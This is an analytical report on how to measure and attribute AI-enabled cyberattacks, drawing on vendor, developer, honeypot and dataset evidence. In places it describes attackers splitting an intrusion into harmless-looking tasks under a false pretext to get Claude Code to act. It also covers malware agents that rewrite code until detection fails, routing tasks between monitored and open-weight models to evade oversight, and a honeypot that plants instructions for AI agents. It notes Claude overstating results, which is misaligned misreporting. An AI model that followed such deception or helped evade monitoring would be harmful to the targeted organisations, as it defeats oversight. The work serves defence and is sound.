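The most cited figure for the volume of AI-enabled activity is CrowdStrike's 89% rise in 2025, which counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not CrowdStrike found AI in a particular attack. The report describes an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". However, CrowdStrike's press release (2026) announced that "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", and the Paris Peace Forum repeated the number as a rise in AI-enabled operations.

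Attacks by groups that use AI can rise much faster than attacks that involve AI. Suppose a group carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used a model to write phishing messages in ten of them each year. The group's attacks rose by 89%, but the number that involved AI stayed at ten.

The way an analyst picks the groups also matters, because a busy group leaves more evidence and investigators are more likely to discover that it uses AI. A list of known AI users will then contain many groups whose activity was growing anyway. For example, the groups CrowdStrike identifies as AI users include Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get remote jobs under false identities. Its activity doubled in 2025, and a group this prolific could account for a good part of the total rise. CrowdStrike's chapter on AI doesn't explain how the company classified groups, or whether it compared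 the same groups in both years. A chart in that chapter shows that AI-related incidents rose by between 16% and 134%, depending on the stage of attack.

CrowdStrike does describe its evidence for individual cases, and some of it is strong. The Russian malware LAMEHUG contained written instructions for a language model and sent them to an online service to obtain commands. Two types of ransomware shared encryption errors typical of code from WormGPT, a model sold to criminals. In other cases the company concluded only that a group had "likely" used AI. It also found that LAMEHUG was no more effective than ordinary malware, so even confirmed use of AI does not necessarily make attackers more capable.

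Unit 42 relies more on style. It judged scripts from a ransomware attack to be consistent with AI assistance because they had unusually thorough comments and many variants built from a template. In an extortion case, it drew a similar conclusion from the steady tone and timing of the attackers' messages. These clues are becoming less reliable as legitimate programmers and office workers adopt the same models, because attackers can now copy AI-written code without using a model themselves. Unit 42 also acknowledges that it can't observe much of the activity, because it takes place on attackers' own computers.

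Investigators sometimes get to examine those computers. In one case, Unit 42 found traces of two commercial coding assistants in the attackers' directories, along with an AI agent. When the first exploit failed, the agent chose on its own to survey ten product families for known critical flaws and moved on to more valuable ones. The campaign had limited impact. Evidence this good usually depends on a mistake by the attacker, as in the Amazon case, so the number of such cases partly reflects how careless attackers are.

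AI developers, by contrast, know that somebody used their model but often not whether an attack followed. Mengesha and colleagues cite data that Anthropic supplied to Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic confirmed 793 malicious users. The median user sought help with about 15 ATT&CK techniques, and the most active with 40 to 50. A repeat count a year later would show a trend only if Anthropic had searched equally hard in both years and attackers had not moved to other models.

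Anthropic found that the particular techniques people asked about distinguished its highest-risk users, but it expects this to become less informative as more attackers ask about the same ones. The better clue would then be scaffolding, the code and tools that attackers build around a model so that it can carry out several stages of an attack on its own. A monitor that still counts techniques could miss the more important change in how attackers use scaffolding.

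Victims' reports are a weaker source of warning. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and roughly 4,400 (6%) referred to AI. The true share is likely higher because most victims cannot tell whether a model wrote the messages that deceived them.

In its 2026 threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike found that leads (events its analysts had to check) triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. But companies now run many AI agents, and an agent doing legitimate work can set off the same alarms in security software as an intruder.

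### Prices on criminal markets

Criminals buy and sell attack tools, and if AI made the tools easier to produce, their prices should fall. An analyst can track the price of one tool, or combine the prices of several in an index like the one DeepMind proposed for the cost of attacks.

CrowdStrike publishes average prices for three types of tool, and these did not fall overall between 2024 and 2025. Loaders, which install other malware on a victim's computer, became 17.7% cheaper. Crypters, which disguise malware from antivirus software, became 11.4% more expensive, and stealers, which collect saved passwords, became 10.8% more expensive. An index weighting the three equally would have risen by 1.5%.

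This is weak evidence against a rise in capability. If AI brings in new attackers, they add to demand and can push prices up even as tools become cheaper to make. Police raids on sellers reduce supply. A crypter that defeats better antivirus software may cost more than last year's because it is a better product. And an attacker who uses a model to write malware no longer needs to buy it, so the market could shrink without any change in price.

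The price of access to AI itself may be more informative. The Paris Peace Forum describes sellers who resell accounts on mainstream models, offer models with the safeguards bypassed, or adapt open-weight models for crime. Regular records of what these services charge and what their models can do would show how much an unskilled attacker must pay for a given ability. Some products, such as the lightweight model KawaiiGPT, are free, so prices would be of little use without tests of the models.

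Counts of how often criminals mention AI are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The white paper cites an industry estimate that mentions of malicious AI tools on underground platforms grew by about 200% between 2023 and 2024. CrowdStrike examined forum discussions in 2025 and found that mentions of a model rose mainly when its developer released a new version, users commented on its performance or the service broke down. These posts were about the product, and many of the people who wrote them may never have attacked anyone.

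### Decoys and internet scans

All the figures on completed attacks depend on a victim or a security firm noticing the attack. Researchers can avoid this dependence with a honeypot, a decoy system that has no legitimate users, so almost any activity on it is suspicious. They control the decoy, so they can keep it unchanged for years and compare the activity it records from one year to the next.

Palisade Research, a US non-profit, built a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attackers, to detect AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the server, which appears to offer a poorly protected remote login. The text it returns contains hidden instructions to language models. An ordinary attack script ignores these instructions, whereas an AI agent may follow them. A curious person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured response time. A reply that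 followed the instructions within a second or two suggested a model, because a person would need longer to read them and type.

In about three months the server recorded more than eight million attempted attacks and eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. The trial began in late 2024 and models have improved greatly since, so the figure is now useful mainly as a baseline. The rate is also low because many simple scripts try passwords on every server they can find. A repeat of the experiment could miss more agents, because developers now train their models to ignore instructions planted by strangers. An agent that ignored them would look like an ordinary script, so the measured rate could fall even if the real rate rose.

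CrowdStrike used a different kind of decoy after a wave of credential theft from software developers in November 2025. It published working credentials for a decoy cloud environment in a public code repository. One intruder used them to explore the account, then tried to run an Anthropic model in seven of the cloud provider's regions. This is a single observation, but it shows an attacker looking for AI access at someone else's expense, as in the November 2025 cloud intrusion that Sysdig investigated. Decoys of either kind mostly attract people who attack whatever they find, because a group that has chosen a particular bank or ministry has no reason to visit one.

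Internet-wide scanning looks for the attackers' own equipment. A scanner tries to connect to every public internet address and records the replies, from which many programs can be recognised. Censys, which sells such data, scanned for ARTEX, a Chinese-made, open-source tool that uses a language model to conduct penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) with little supervision. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) reported 1,465 hosts running exposed copies and noted that several threat groups had been linked to the tool.

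It is uncertain how many of these belonged to attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth were used alongside other malicious tools, which would be about 147 hosts. Some of the rest may belong to professional testers or people trying the software out. But the scan misses any copies hidden from the internet, and a careful attacker would hide theirs.

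Lake (2026), in *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools*, argues that such tools expose the limits of secondhand threat intelligence and make direct scanning essential. Censys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but there is a good argument for it, since a scan can find an attack tool before any victim reports an attack. The scan results do not show that there are 1,465 unreported campaigns, or even 147, because one campaign can use many hosts and a host can sit idle. For early warning, the weekly change in the number of hosts would be more useful than the total, though it could mislead if attackers responded to publicity by hiding their copies of the tool.

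### Attributing a trend to AI

Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were getting worse, using only public sources. Their method separates harm, measured by the number of successful attacks (*H*), from exposure, measured by the number of attempts (*E*). The harm per attempt is *H*/*E*. They classify the trend as escalating when both *E* and *H*/*E* rise. When *E* rises but *H*/*E* falls, they call it mitigating, because defences seem to be working better even if total harm is growing. If the data do not show whether each is rising or falling, they leave the trend unclassified.

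The researchers compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, for financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees. In Verizon's data, confirmed breaches rose about 40%, from 927 to 1,300, across financial firms of all sizes, but fell from 117 to 50 among firms known to be large. They attributed the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations supply Verizon with data. Verizon did not know the size of the firm for most of the breaches (648 in the first year and 892 in the second).

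The researchers found no record of which breaches involved AI, so they assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now do. This meant they didn't have to identify the AI-enabled attacks, but it turned a question about AI into one about attacks in general. Exposure was even harder to estimate, because attackers don't announce their attempts and firms seldom report the ones that fail. News-based incident databases helped little because they contained only one to four matching incidents a year, and the researchers declined to classify the trend.

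That was the right decision given the evidence they had. Readers might have taken a total of 1,300 breaches as an alarming rise in AI-enabled crime, or a total of 50 as a success for the banks. The researchers suggest that government authorities, which receive breach reports directly from financial firms, may have enough data to answer the question.

The framework usually handles incomplete data by comparing two periods with the same method, so that any constant bias cancels out. If investigators miss 90% of cases in both years, a doubling of recorded cases still indicates a doubling of real ones. But for AI-enabled attacks, the bias changes if investigators get better at recognising AI from one year to the next.

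The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar conclusion. It found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. It remained uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish.

The Paris Peace Forum argues in a white paper that governments can assume attackers use AI in most cases, and should ask how much capability it adds and what effects it has rather than how often it is used. Interpol adds in the same paper that AI may be only one factor in a broader criminal scheme. The Forum's proposal is a sensible guide to which data to collect, because a hospital with 29 minutes to stop an intruder has the same deadline whether or not the intruder used AI.

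The cause still matters for forecasting. If stolen passwords are behind the faster thefts, the trend should level off as organisations adopt stronger logins. If AI is behind them, attacks may keep accelerating as open-weight models improve, and restricting access to models could slow the trend. Analysts could try to distinguish the two causes by timing each step of an attack separately. AI should shorten the steps where an attacker writes code or works out how an unfamiliar network is arranged more than steps that depend on a victim, such as waiting for an employee to open a message. If both kinds of step sped up equally, AI would be a less likely explanation. Breakout time and time to data theft each combine several steps in a single number, so this comparison requires the underlying case records.

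## Who sees which part of an attack

No organisation holds all the case records needed to separate AI's effect from other causes. An attacker might ask a model to write an exploit, send the exploit to a company's web server, and then run commands on the company's machines. The model's developer may have a record of the request, and a network security firm may have a record of the traffic. An endpoint security firm, which protects individual machines such as laptops and servers, may have a record of the commands. The victim, its insurer and the police usually learn of the attack later, if at all.

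### AI developers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record users' requests, the model's answers, the tools the model uses and account details such as email addresses. It can therefore notice an attack while the attackers are still preparing it, and it sometimes learns how they organise their work. In an influence operation covered in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports.

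An AI developer seldom learns whether an attack that used its model succeeded. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used the model to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. A developer's records therefore contain much more about preparation than about the stages where the damage happens.

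How long a developer keeps conversations depends on its policies and the customer's contract. Guru and colleagues worked from a summary of each account's activity. A summary can outlast the conversation, but nobody can search it for details it omits.

### Network and endpoint security firms

Network security firms analyse the traffic that enters, leaves and crosses an organisation's network. They can detect malware arriving, an attacker's connection to a controlling server, and movement from one machine to another. They don't see the attacker's requests to a model, which normally go from the attacker's own computer to the model's developer. Malware like LAMEHUG is an exception, because it contacts a model from the victim's machine and so leaves a trace in the victim's traffic.

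Endpoint security firms record processes, files and behaviour on individual machines. They see the theft most closely, but by then the attacker may have finished using AI elsewhere. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* adds that AI makes different attackers' code more alike and removes the linguistic habits that analysts use to recognise a group. As a result, an endpoint firm may be unable to identify either the AI model used in an attack or the person responsible.

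*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation in which the attackers' AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware. If so, the agents rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic could observe this loop, but an endpoint firm would have seen only the malware samples it managed to catch, which would have appeared separate.

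Telemetry is bulky and costs money to store, so organisations often delete it after a fixed period. That period matters because breaches take a long time to find. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) cites an average of eight months to identify and contain one. Equifax noticed its intruders 141 days after their first scan. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, investigators could have reconstructed the theft but not the scan or the first entry in March.

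### Victims, insurers and police

The victim knows best what an attack cost and which systems mattered, but often has few technical records of its own. Gérôme Billois of the consultancy Wavestone writes in the Paris Peace Forum's white paper that most large companies his firm advises barely monitor how AI systems are used on their networks. Such a company could miss an intruder who runs a model at its expense, as the cloud intruder did in November 2025.

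An insurer learns of an attack when a customer makes a claim. It has reason to keep claims for years because it uses them to price later policies, and claims record losses more carefully than most other sources do. But claims leave out uninsured victims and losses too small to claim, and an insurer has little reason to find out whether the attacker used AI if the payment is the same either way.

Police receive complaints and sometimes seize attackers' computers, which can provide the firmest evidence of AI use. They can also compel other observers to hand over records, so they are well placed to assemble a whole case, but they pursue few cases. Interpol notes in the white paper that stigma and underreporting hide many victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. It also finds trends hard to compare across countries.

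### How evidence of AI use gets lost

The white paper is the first from INTAiC, which the Paris Peace Forum set up as a network of AI developers, security firms, researchers and public agencies. The main problem it identifies is that evidence of AI use is lost between one observer and the next, because the records of network and endpoint firms normally include no reference to a model.

Pooling the records would not by itself solve this. They come in different formats, cover different time scales and fall under different legal and secrecy rules. An analyst also needs a shared detail to tell that a request in one set and a file in another belong to the same attack. OpenAI (2025) found such a detail when it banned Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing. At least one account's registered email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages, and the activity overlapped with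 groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. An attacker who used separate addresses for the account and the messages would not have left that link.

Analysts also have no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related. Sysdig inferred AI use from clues in the code, while Amazon had the attacker's own plans. One firm might count both cases as AI-enabled, and another might count only Amazon's. MITRE's new ATT&CK entries for AI-enabled techniques give analysts shared names, but they don't specify how much evidence an analyst needs before using one.

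Governments have the same problem. Egan and Nie write that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities. Even when AI isn't involved, establishing the cause of an incident can take months. When Australia's online census failed in 2016, officials and the public suspected a foreign state, but investigators eventually found that the system was poorly prepared and the attack was amateur.

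### The espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

The best-known report from an AI developer is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

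The attackers built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing defences. Claude surveyed networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

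Anthropic could see the requests, their timing and the data the attackers fed back to the model. From this it estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It didn't define a unit of work, so the figure can't be compared with figures for other campaigns. The figure also excludes building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did this part and that it was the hardest. He estimated that without AI the whole campaign would have needed about ten people.

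Claude often overstated its results to the attackers, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the conversations alone were poor evidence of which intrusions had succeeded. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but didn't explain how it had checked them. CyberScoop's article nevertheless began by describing at least 30 organisations as breached.

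Anthropic described each stage of the campaign but published no indicators of compromise, victims' names or original prompts. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) objected that other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. Those partners could check at least part of the account, which other organisations had no means of doing.

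The researcher Kevin Beaumont also complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. If so, defenders had less need of Anthropic's indicators. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, raised a more serious objection for early warning. She pointed out that the report did not show which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, or how often people had to step in. Without that information, outsiders cannot estimate the uplift from AI.

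The attribution to China is equally hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with known Chinese groups, the choice of targets, activity during office hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the group wanted to be noticed.

Some of the missing detail came in June 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic had detected the campaign. Defenders could have used it in September 2025. Guru and colleagues explained that the attackers had entered one network through a flaw in a public web server, then used stolen keys and cloud credentials to move further in. The researchers also counted 30 techniques across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 categories.

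### Other reports by developers

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described an extortion campaign by a single criminal. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems, helped steal data and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The ransom note and other examples Anthropic published were simulated. Anthropic shared technical indicators only with partners and did not say whether anyone paid.

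Anthropic reported 17 or more organisations in this case and about 30 in the espionage case. These figures measure different things, as do those in its September 2026 report, so the higher second figure is not evidence of growth.

| Campaign | Organisations | What the figure counts | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 | "Potentially" affected in a month | No total |
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 | Targeted | "A handful" |
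| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | 42 | Targets tracked | At least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, 2025–26 | About 50 | Targeted | No total |

The extortion campaign may well have had more victims than the espionage campaign. A rough success rate can be estimated only for the hacktivist case, where it was at least one in three.

The September 2026 report addresses some of the 2025 criticism by listing indicators of compromise for several cases. It also links the Russian espionage group to public research by others. Microsoft had described in July how the group delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic added how the attackers had used AI, so a reader needs both reports to understand the operation. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse", so they should not be treated as a representative sample.

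OpenAI's reports also cover only selected cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but that total includes scams and influence operations as well as cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. That conclusion is over a year old and applies only to the activity OpenAI could see.

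Google has a wider view than most developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models, Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and the group's own research. Even so, in June 2026 Google could confirm only one case in which an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told a US House subcommittee that Google expected other such exploits to be in use already. The confirmed case is firm evidence that attackers can develop exploits this way, but it is almost no help in estimating how often this happens.

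### What the reports leave out

Developers rarely publish the total number of malicious accounts they find. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were a subset, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK. The sample probably underrepresents attackers who asked for little or whom Anthropic banned quickly.

Detection rates are also missing, and a developer cannot calculate them by counting what it caught. It could estimate them by comparing independent sources. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds misuse through its own tools and staff, intelligence partners and public information. Suppose outside tips identified 100 malicious accounts and the company's tools had already flagged 40 of them. The tools' detection rate would be about 40%, so if they had flagged 400 malicious accounts in total, the total number of malicious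 accounts would be about 1,000. This estimate would be too low if the tips mostly concerned conspicuous attackers whom the tools also caught easily. Some misuse does get past the tools, as when Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside researchers.

Outsiders almost never get the raw records, so they can't check a developer's judgement that an account was malicious or that AI made a difference. Developers could fix this by giving a few researchers confidential access, without publishing victims' data or working attack code.

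Data on failed attempts would add the most to early warning. A developer knows which requests its model refused, which exploits didn't run and when an attacker gave up. A rise in failures could mean that more people were trying, but if a smaller share of attempts failed, the models could be becoming more useful to attackers. Published cases include little of this information. In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, for example, CSIS found that the attacker went from Claude Code's refusal to a live attack in 40 minutes.

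### Open-weight models and resold accounts

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer cannot see the requests, the refusals, the timing or the account details. It also cannot ban the attacker or warn the targets, as Anthropic did in 2025. The only evidence left is the network traffic and the activity on victims' machines, which rarely shows whether the attacker used a model.

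The Paris Peace Forum white paper describes malicious activity as moving towards open-weight models, but gives no figure for how much. The shift is hard to measure because developers can't see the people who have switched to these models.

Attackers may also use different models at different points in an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, and the attacker in Mexico used both Claude Code and ChatGPT. If an attacker sent only the harmless-looking tasks to a monitored model and the rest to an open-weight one, the monitored model's developer would have records that made the user look innocent.

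Resold access hides less from the developer, which still sees the requests but not who sent them. A reseller typically collects accounts opened with false details and sells their use to others, so one account may carry the work of many people. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a similar arrangement for a different purpose, secretly forwarding almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent about six a day, which would look like ordinary use.

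An attacker using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account, looks like a real customer. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic still found the campaign, so a false identity doesn't always hide malicious behaviour. If the hacktivist had used an open-weight model, its developer wouldn't have seen who was using it or what they were doing with it.

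Resellers can also mislead investigators. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model and stole their login details. Police who seized a customer's computer might find convincing signs that its owner had used Claude, but Anthropic would have no record of the requests.

### Trends across many cases

INTAiC considers records from different observers more useful for spotting shifts across many attacks than for proving that any one attack used AI. During an intrusion, a defender has to detect and contain it, and rarely needs to know whether an AI model wrote the malware. The network's planned annual index is based on this view.

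I think this is right for early warning, because proving AI use in a single case often depends on an attacker's mistake. But measuring uplift still requires some proven cases. An analyst could compare how long each step took in attacks with firm evidence of AI use and in attacks without it. The second group would include some undetected AI use, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. The first group would include many careless attackers, who may be slower or less skilled than the rest.

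Trends from one observer can also mislead. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the likely harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

A second observer could help settle the question. Over the same year, attackers' use of Claude to list the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, a sign that more of them were already inside a network. If endpoint firms had recorded a similar rise on their customers' machines, better detection by Anthropic could not explain it. If they had found no change, analysts would have reason to suspect that the trend came partly from how Anthropic finds and selects accounts.

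## What the existing shared datasets contain and omit

To check an AI developer's trend against other evidence, an analyst could start with the datasets that organisations already share. Most are free and several are very large. But people built them to help defenders repair software, block known attackers or study crime, so few records describe what an attacker did from start to finish.

| Dataset | Who contributes | One record | How soon it appears | Who may use it |
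|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Software makers, researchers and others with authority to assign numbers | A vulnerability | On public disclosure | Anyone |
| CISA's exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue | CISA, using evidence from researchers and companies | A vulnerability that attackers have tried to use | About a day after CISA gets evidence | Anyone |
| EPSS | FIRST and its data partners | The chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability | Daily | Anyone |
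| MITRE ATT&CK | MITRE, from public reports and submissions | A technique and its known users | About twice a year | Anyone |
| VERIS Community Database | Verizon staff and volunteers, from news and official notices | A security incident | Often months later | Anyone |
| Cambridge Cybercrime Centre | The centre's own collection | A forum post or an attack on a decoy, for example | Varies | Academic researchers who sign an agreement |
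| Indicator feeds | Security firms, volunteers, member organisations | A network address or file fingerprint | Usually days, sometimes months | Anyone, members or paying customers |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, largely from news | A harm involving an AI system | Days to months | Anyone |

### Lists of vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a standard number. CISA sponsors the programme and MITRE runs it, but The Record reported that about 90% of the material comes from voluntary contributors worldwide. A published record needs only a number, a description and one public reference. The records contain nothing about attacks, so the list can't show whether attackers are becoming more capable.

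Even the number of new records, which more than doubled in 2026, is hard to interpret. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI, but in June *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributed almost all of the excess over an earlier forecast to GitHub and VulnCheck itself, which had begun assigning many more CVE numbers. Together they had added over 4,300 unexpected records. The forecast was about 43,757 records for the year, and publications were running 46% above it. If the forecast was spread evenly over the months, the excess by June was at least 8,000, and the two organisations explain only about half of it.

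CISA has since proposed changes to the CVE programme, which O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, says are meant to make the records more accurate and the system more resilient. That would help defenders decide what to patch, but the records would still describe flaws rather than attacks.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is closer to what early warning needs. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Failed attempts and attacks on decoys count as exploitation, but scanning and published sample exploits do not. SC Magazine reported that CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving the evidence. Requiring a remedy can delay the listing of the most novel cases, because attackers may be exploiting a zero-day before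 a patch or workaround exists.

KEV grew much faster in late 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. CISA added 172 flaws by the end of July, close to the 152 it had added by then in 2025, but from August onwards it added 152, compared with 72 a year earlier. The share of additions with CVE numbers from 2023 or earlier fell from 22% to 13%, though part of that fall is automatic, because flaws from 2023 were a year older in 2026. Of the 2026 additions, 71% had CVE numbers from that year.

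The jump fits the NCSC's account of a rise in AI-assisted attacks from September and is the most suggestive public signal in any of these datasets, but it is ambiguous. KEV entries show when a flaw was listed, not when it was first attacked. CISA may also have changed how it works, and attackers had about twice as many newly published flaws to choose from. The number of entries that CISA linked to ransomware did not rise (28, compared with 29 a year earlier).

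KEV is also far from complete. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines KEV with three similar catalogues, counted 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of 2026. CISA added 203 flaws to KEV in those months, about 30% of that total. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a program for patient records, and recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws in 23 days. None of the eight flaws was in KEV by 4 December, although attacks on decoys meet CISA's definition of exploitation.

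FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives each vulnerability a score. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* defines the score as the modelled probability of exploitation within 30 days. In principle, errors in these forecasts could give warning. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each have a score of 2%, attackers should exploit about 20 of them in that time. If they exploited 40, and kept exceeding the forecast month after month, they would be doing more than past behaviour predicts. But outsiders can't easily run this check, because the exploitation records behind the model come from private partners. KEV is a poor substitute, since it lists each flaw once and does not record whether attackers used it in a given month.

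### Records of techniques and incidents

An ATT&CK entry describes a technique and lists groups and malware known to have used it, but does not record how often they used it. MITRE relies heavily on public reports, so a group's list of techniques can grow when someone publishes a new analysis of old activity. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of such knowledge bases, warns of selection bias in public reporting and of inconsistent names for the same group.

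The VERIS Community Database comes closest to a public table of incidents. Verizon developed its format, which has fields for the attacker, the actions, the affected systems and the harm, with optional fields for how long each stage of the incident took. Contributors fill in the fields from news stories and official notices, which seldom include this timing. Hospitals are over-represented because US rules require them to disclose breaches. The total for a year also depends on how many cases volunteers have had time to enter.

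The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, at the University of Cambridge, collects posts from underground forums and runs decoys that record denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The Centre has gathered some of this data in much the same way for years, which makes that data useful for studying trends. The data could reveal a change in what criminals discuss or in the number of these attacks, but it would reveal little about how intruders behave inside a company's network.

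Databases of AI incidents have the opposite problem, because few of their records involve a break-in. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). They include a fatal self-driving car crash and a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error. Contributors reliably fill in basic fields, such as the date and the harmed party, but not optional ones such as the attacker's intent. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) adds that such databases favour newsworthy cases and can take months to include a report.

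MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data, and the AI Vulnerability Database lists weaknesses in those systems. Neither is meant to cover attacks that use AI against other targets, such as using a chatbot to break into an ordinary web server, though their names could suggest otherwise.

### How little the indicator feeds overlap

Organisations share far more indicators than incident records. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of malware fingerprints, mostly using data from December 2017 to July 2018. Among address feeds covering the same type of activity, the share of addresses that appeared in only one feed was 73% for scanning, 88% for password guessing and over 97% for each of the other four types. The largest malware feed had 944,257 fingerprints, almost none of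 which appeared in any other feed.

A "network telescope" that monitors more than 16 million largely unused internet addresses provided an independent measure of scanning. In three months it recorded 20.7 million addresses scanning the internet, and all the scanning feeds together contained fewer than 2% of them. Some feeds may leave out minor scanners on purpose, but the feeds contained only about 10% of even the scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Data from 2016 showed the same low overlap.

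Paying more does not solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two leading threat intelligence vendors in a market where services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences forbid customers to pass the data to researchers, so one of the team analysed it while working as an intern at a customer. For the 22 attack groups that both vendors tracked, an average of only 2.5% of file fingerprints, 2.8% of network addresses and 4.0% of domain names appeared in both feeds. The second vendor listed these shared indicators more than a month after the first on average, though this rests on only a few dozen indicators.

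Later studies with different designs found similar gaps. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compared the targets of denial-of-service attacks, so its results concern attacks and not just indicators. The targets recorded by the security company Netscout overlapped by only 2% to 6% with those recorded by each academic monitoring project. The overlap rose to 20% for targets that all four academic projects had recorded, which suggests that only a minority of attacks are conspicuous to everyone. *TIBlender* (2026) collected indicators from social media, 1,126 of which also appeared in six public feeds. It detected 18.7% of these before the feeds listed them.

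### What low overlap implies

Two lists of the same group's indicators can't both be nearly complete if they have little in common. Suppose two vendors each list the indicators they have found for one group, and only 4% of the combined entries appear on both lists. Even if the two lists together contained every indicator the group left behind, the shorter one would contain at most 52% of them. If the vendors found indicators independently and at the same rate, each list would contain only about 8%. The true share could be higher if the vendors monitor different kinds of customers, or lower if both mainly find the most conspicuous indicators.

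However, this is a share of indicators, and the share of attacks could be much larger. An attacker may use hundreds of addresses, so two vendors can detect the same campaign through different ones. Both vendors in Bouwman's study knew about all 22 groups.

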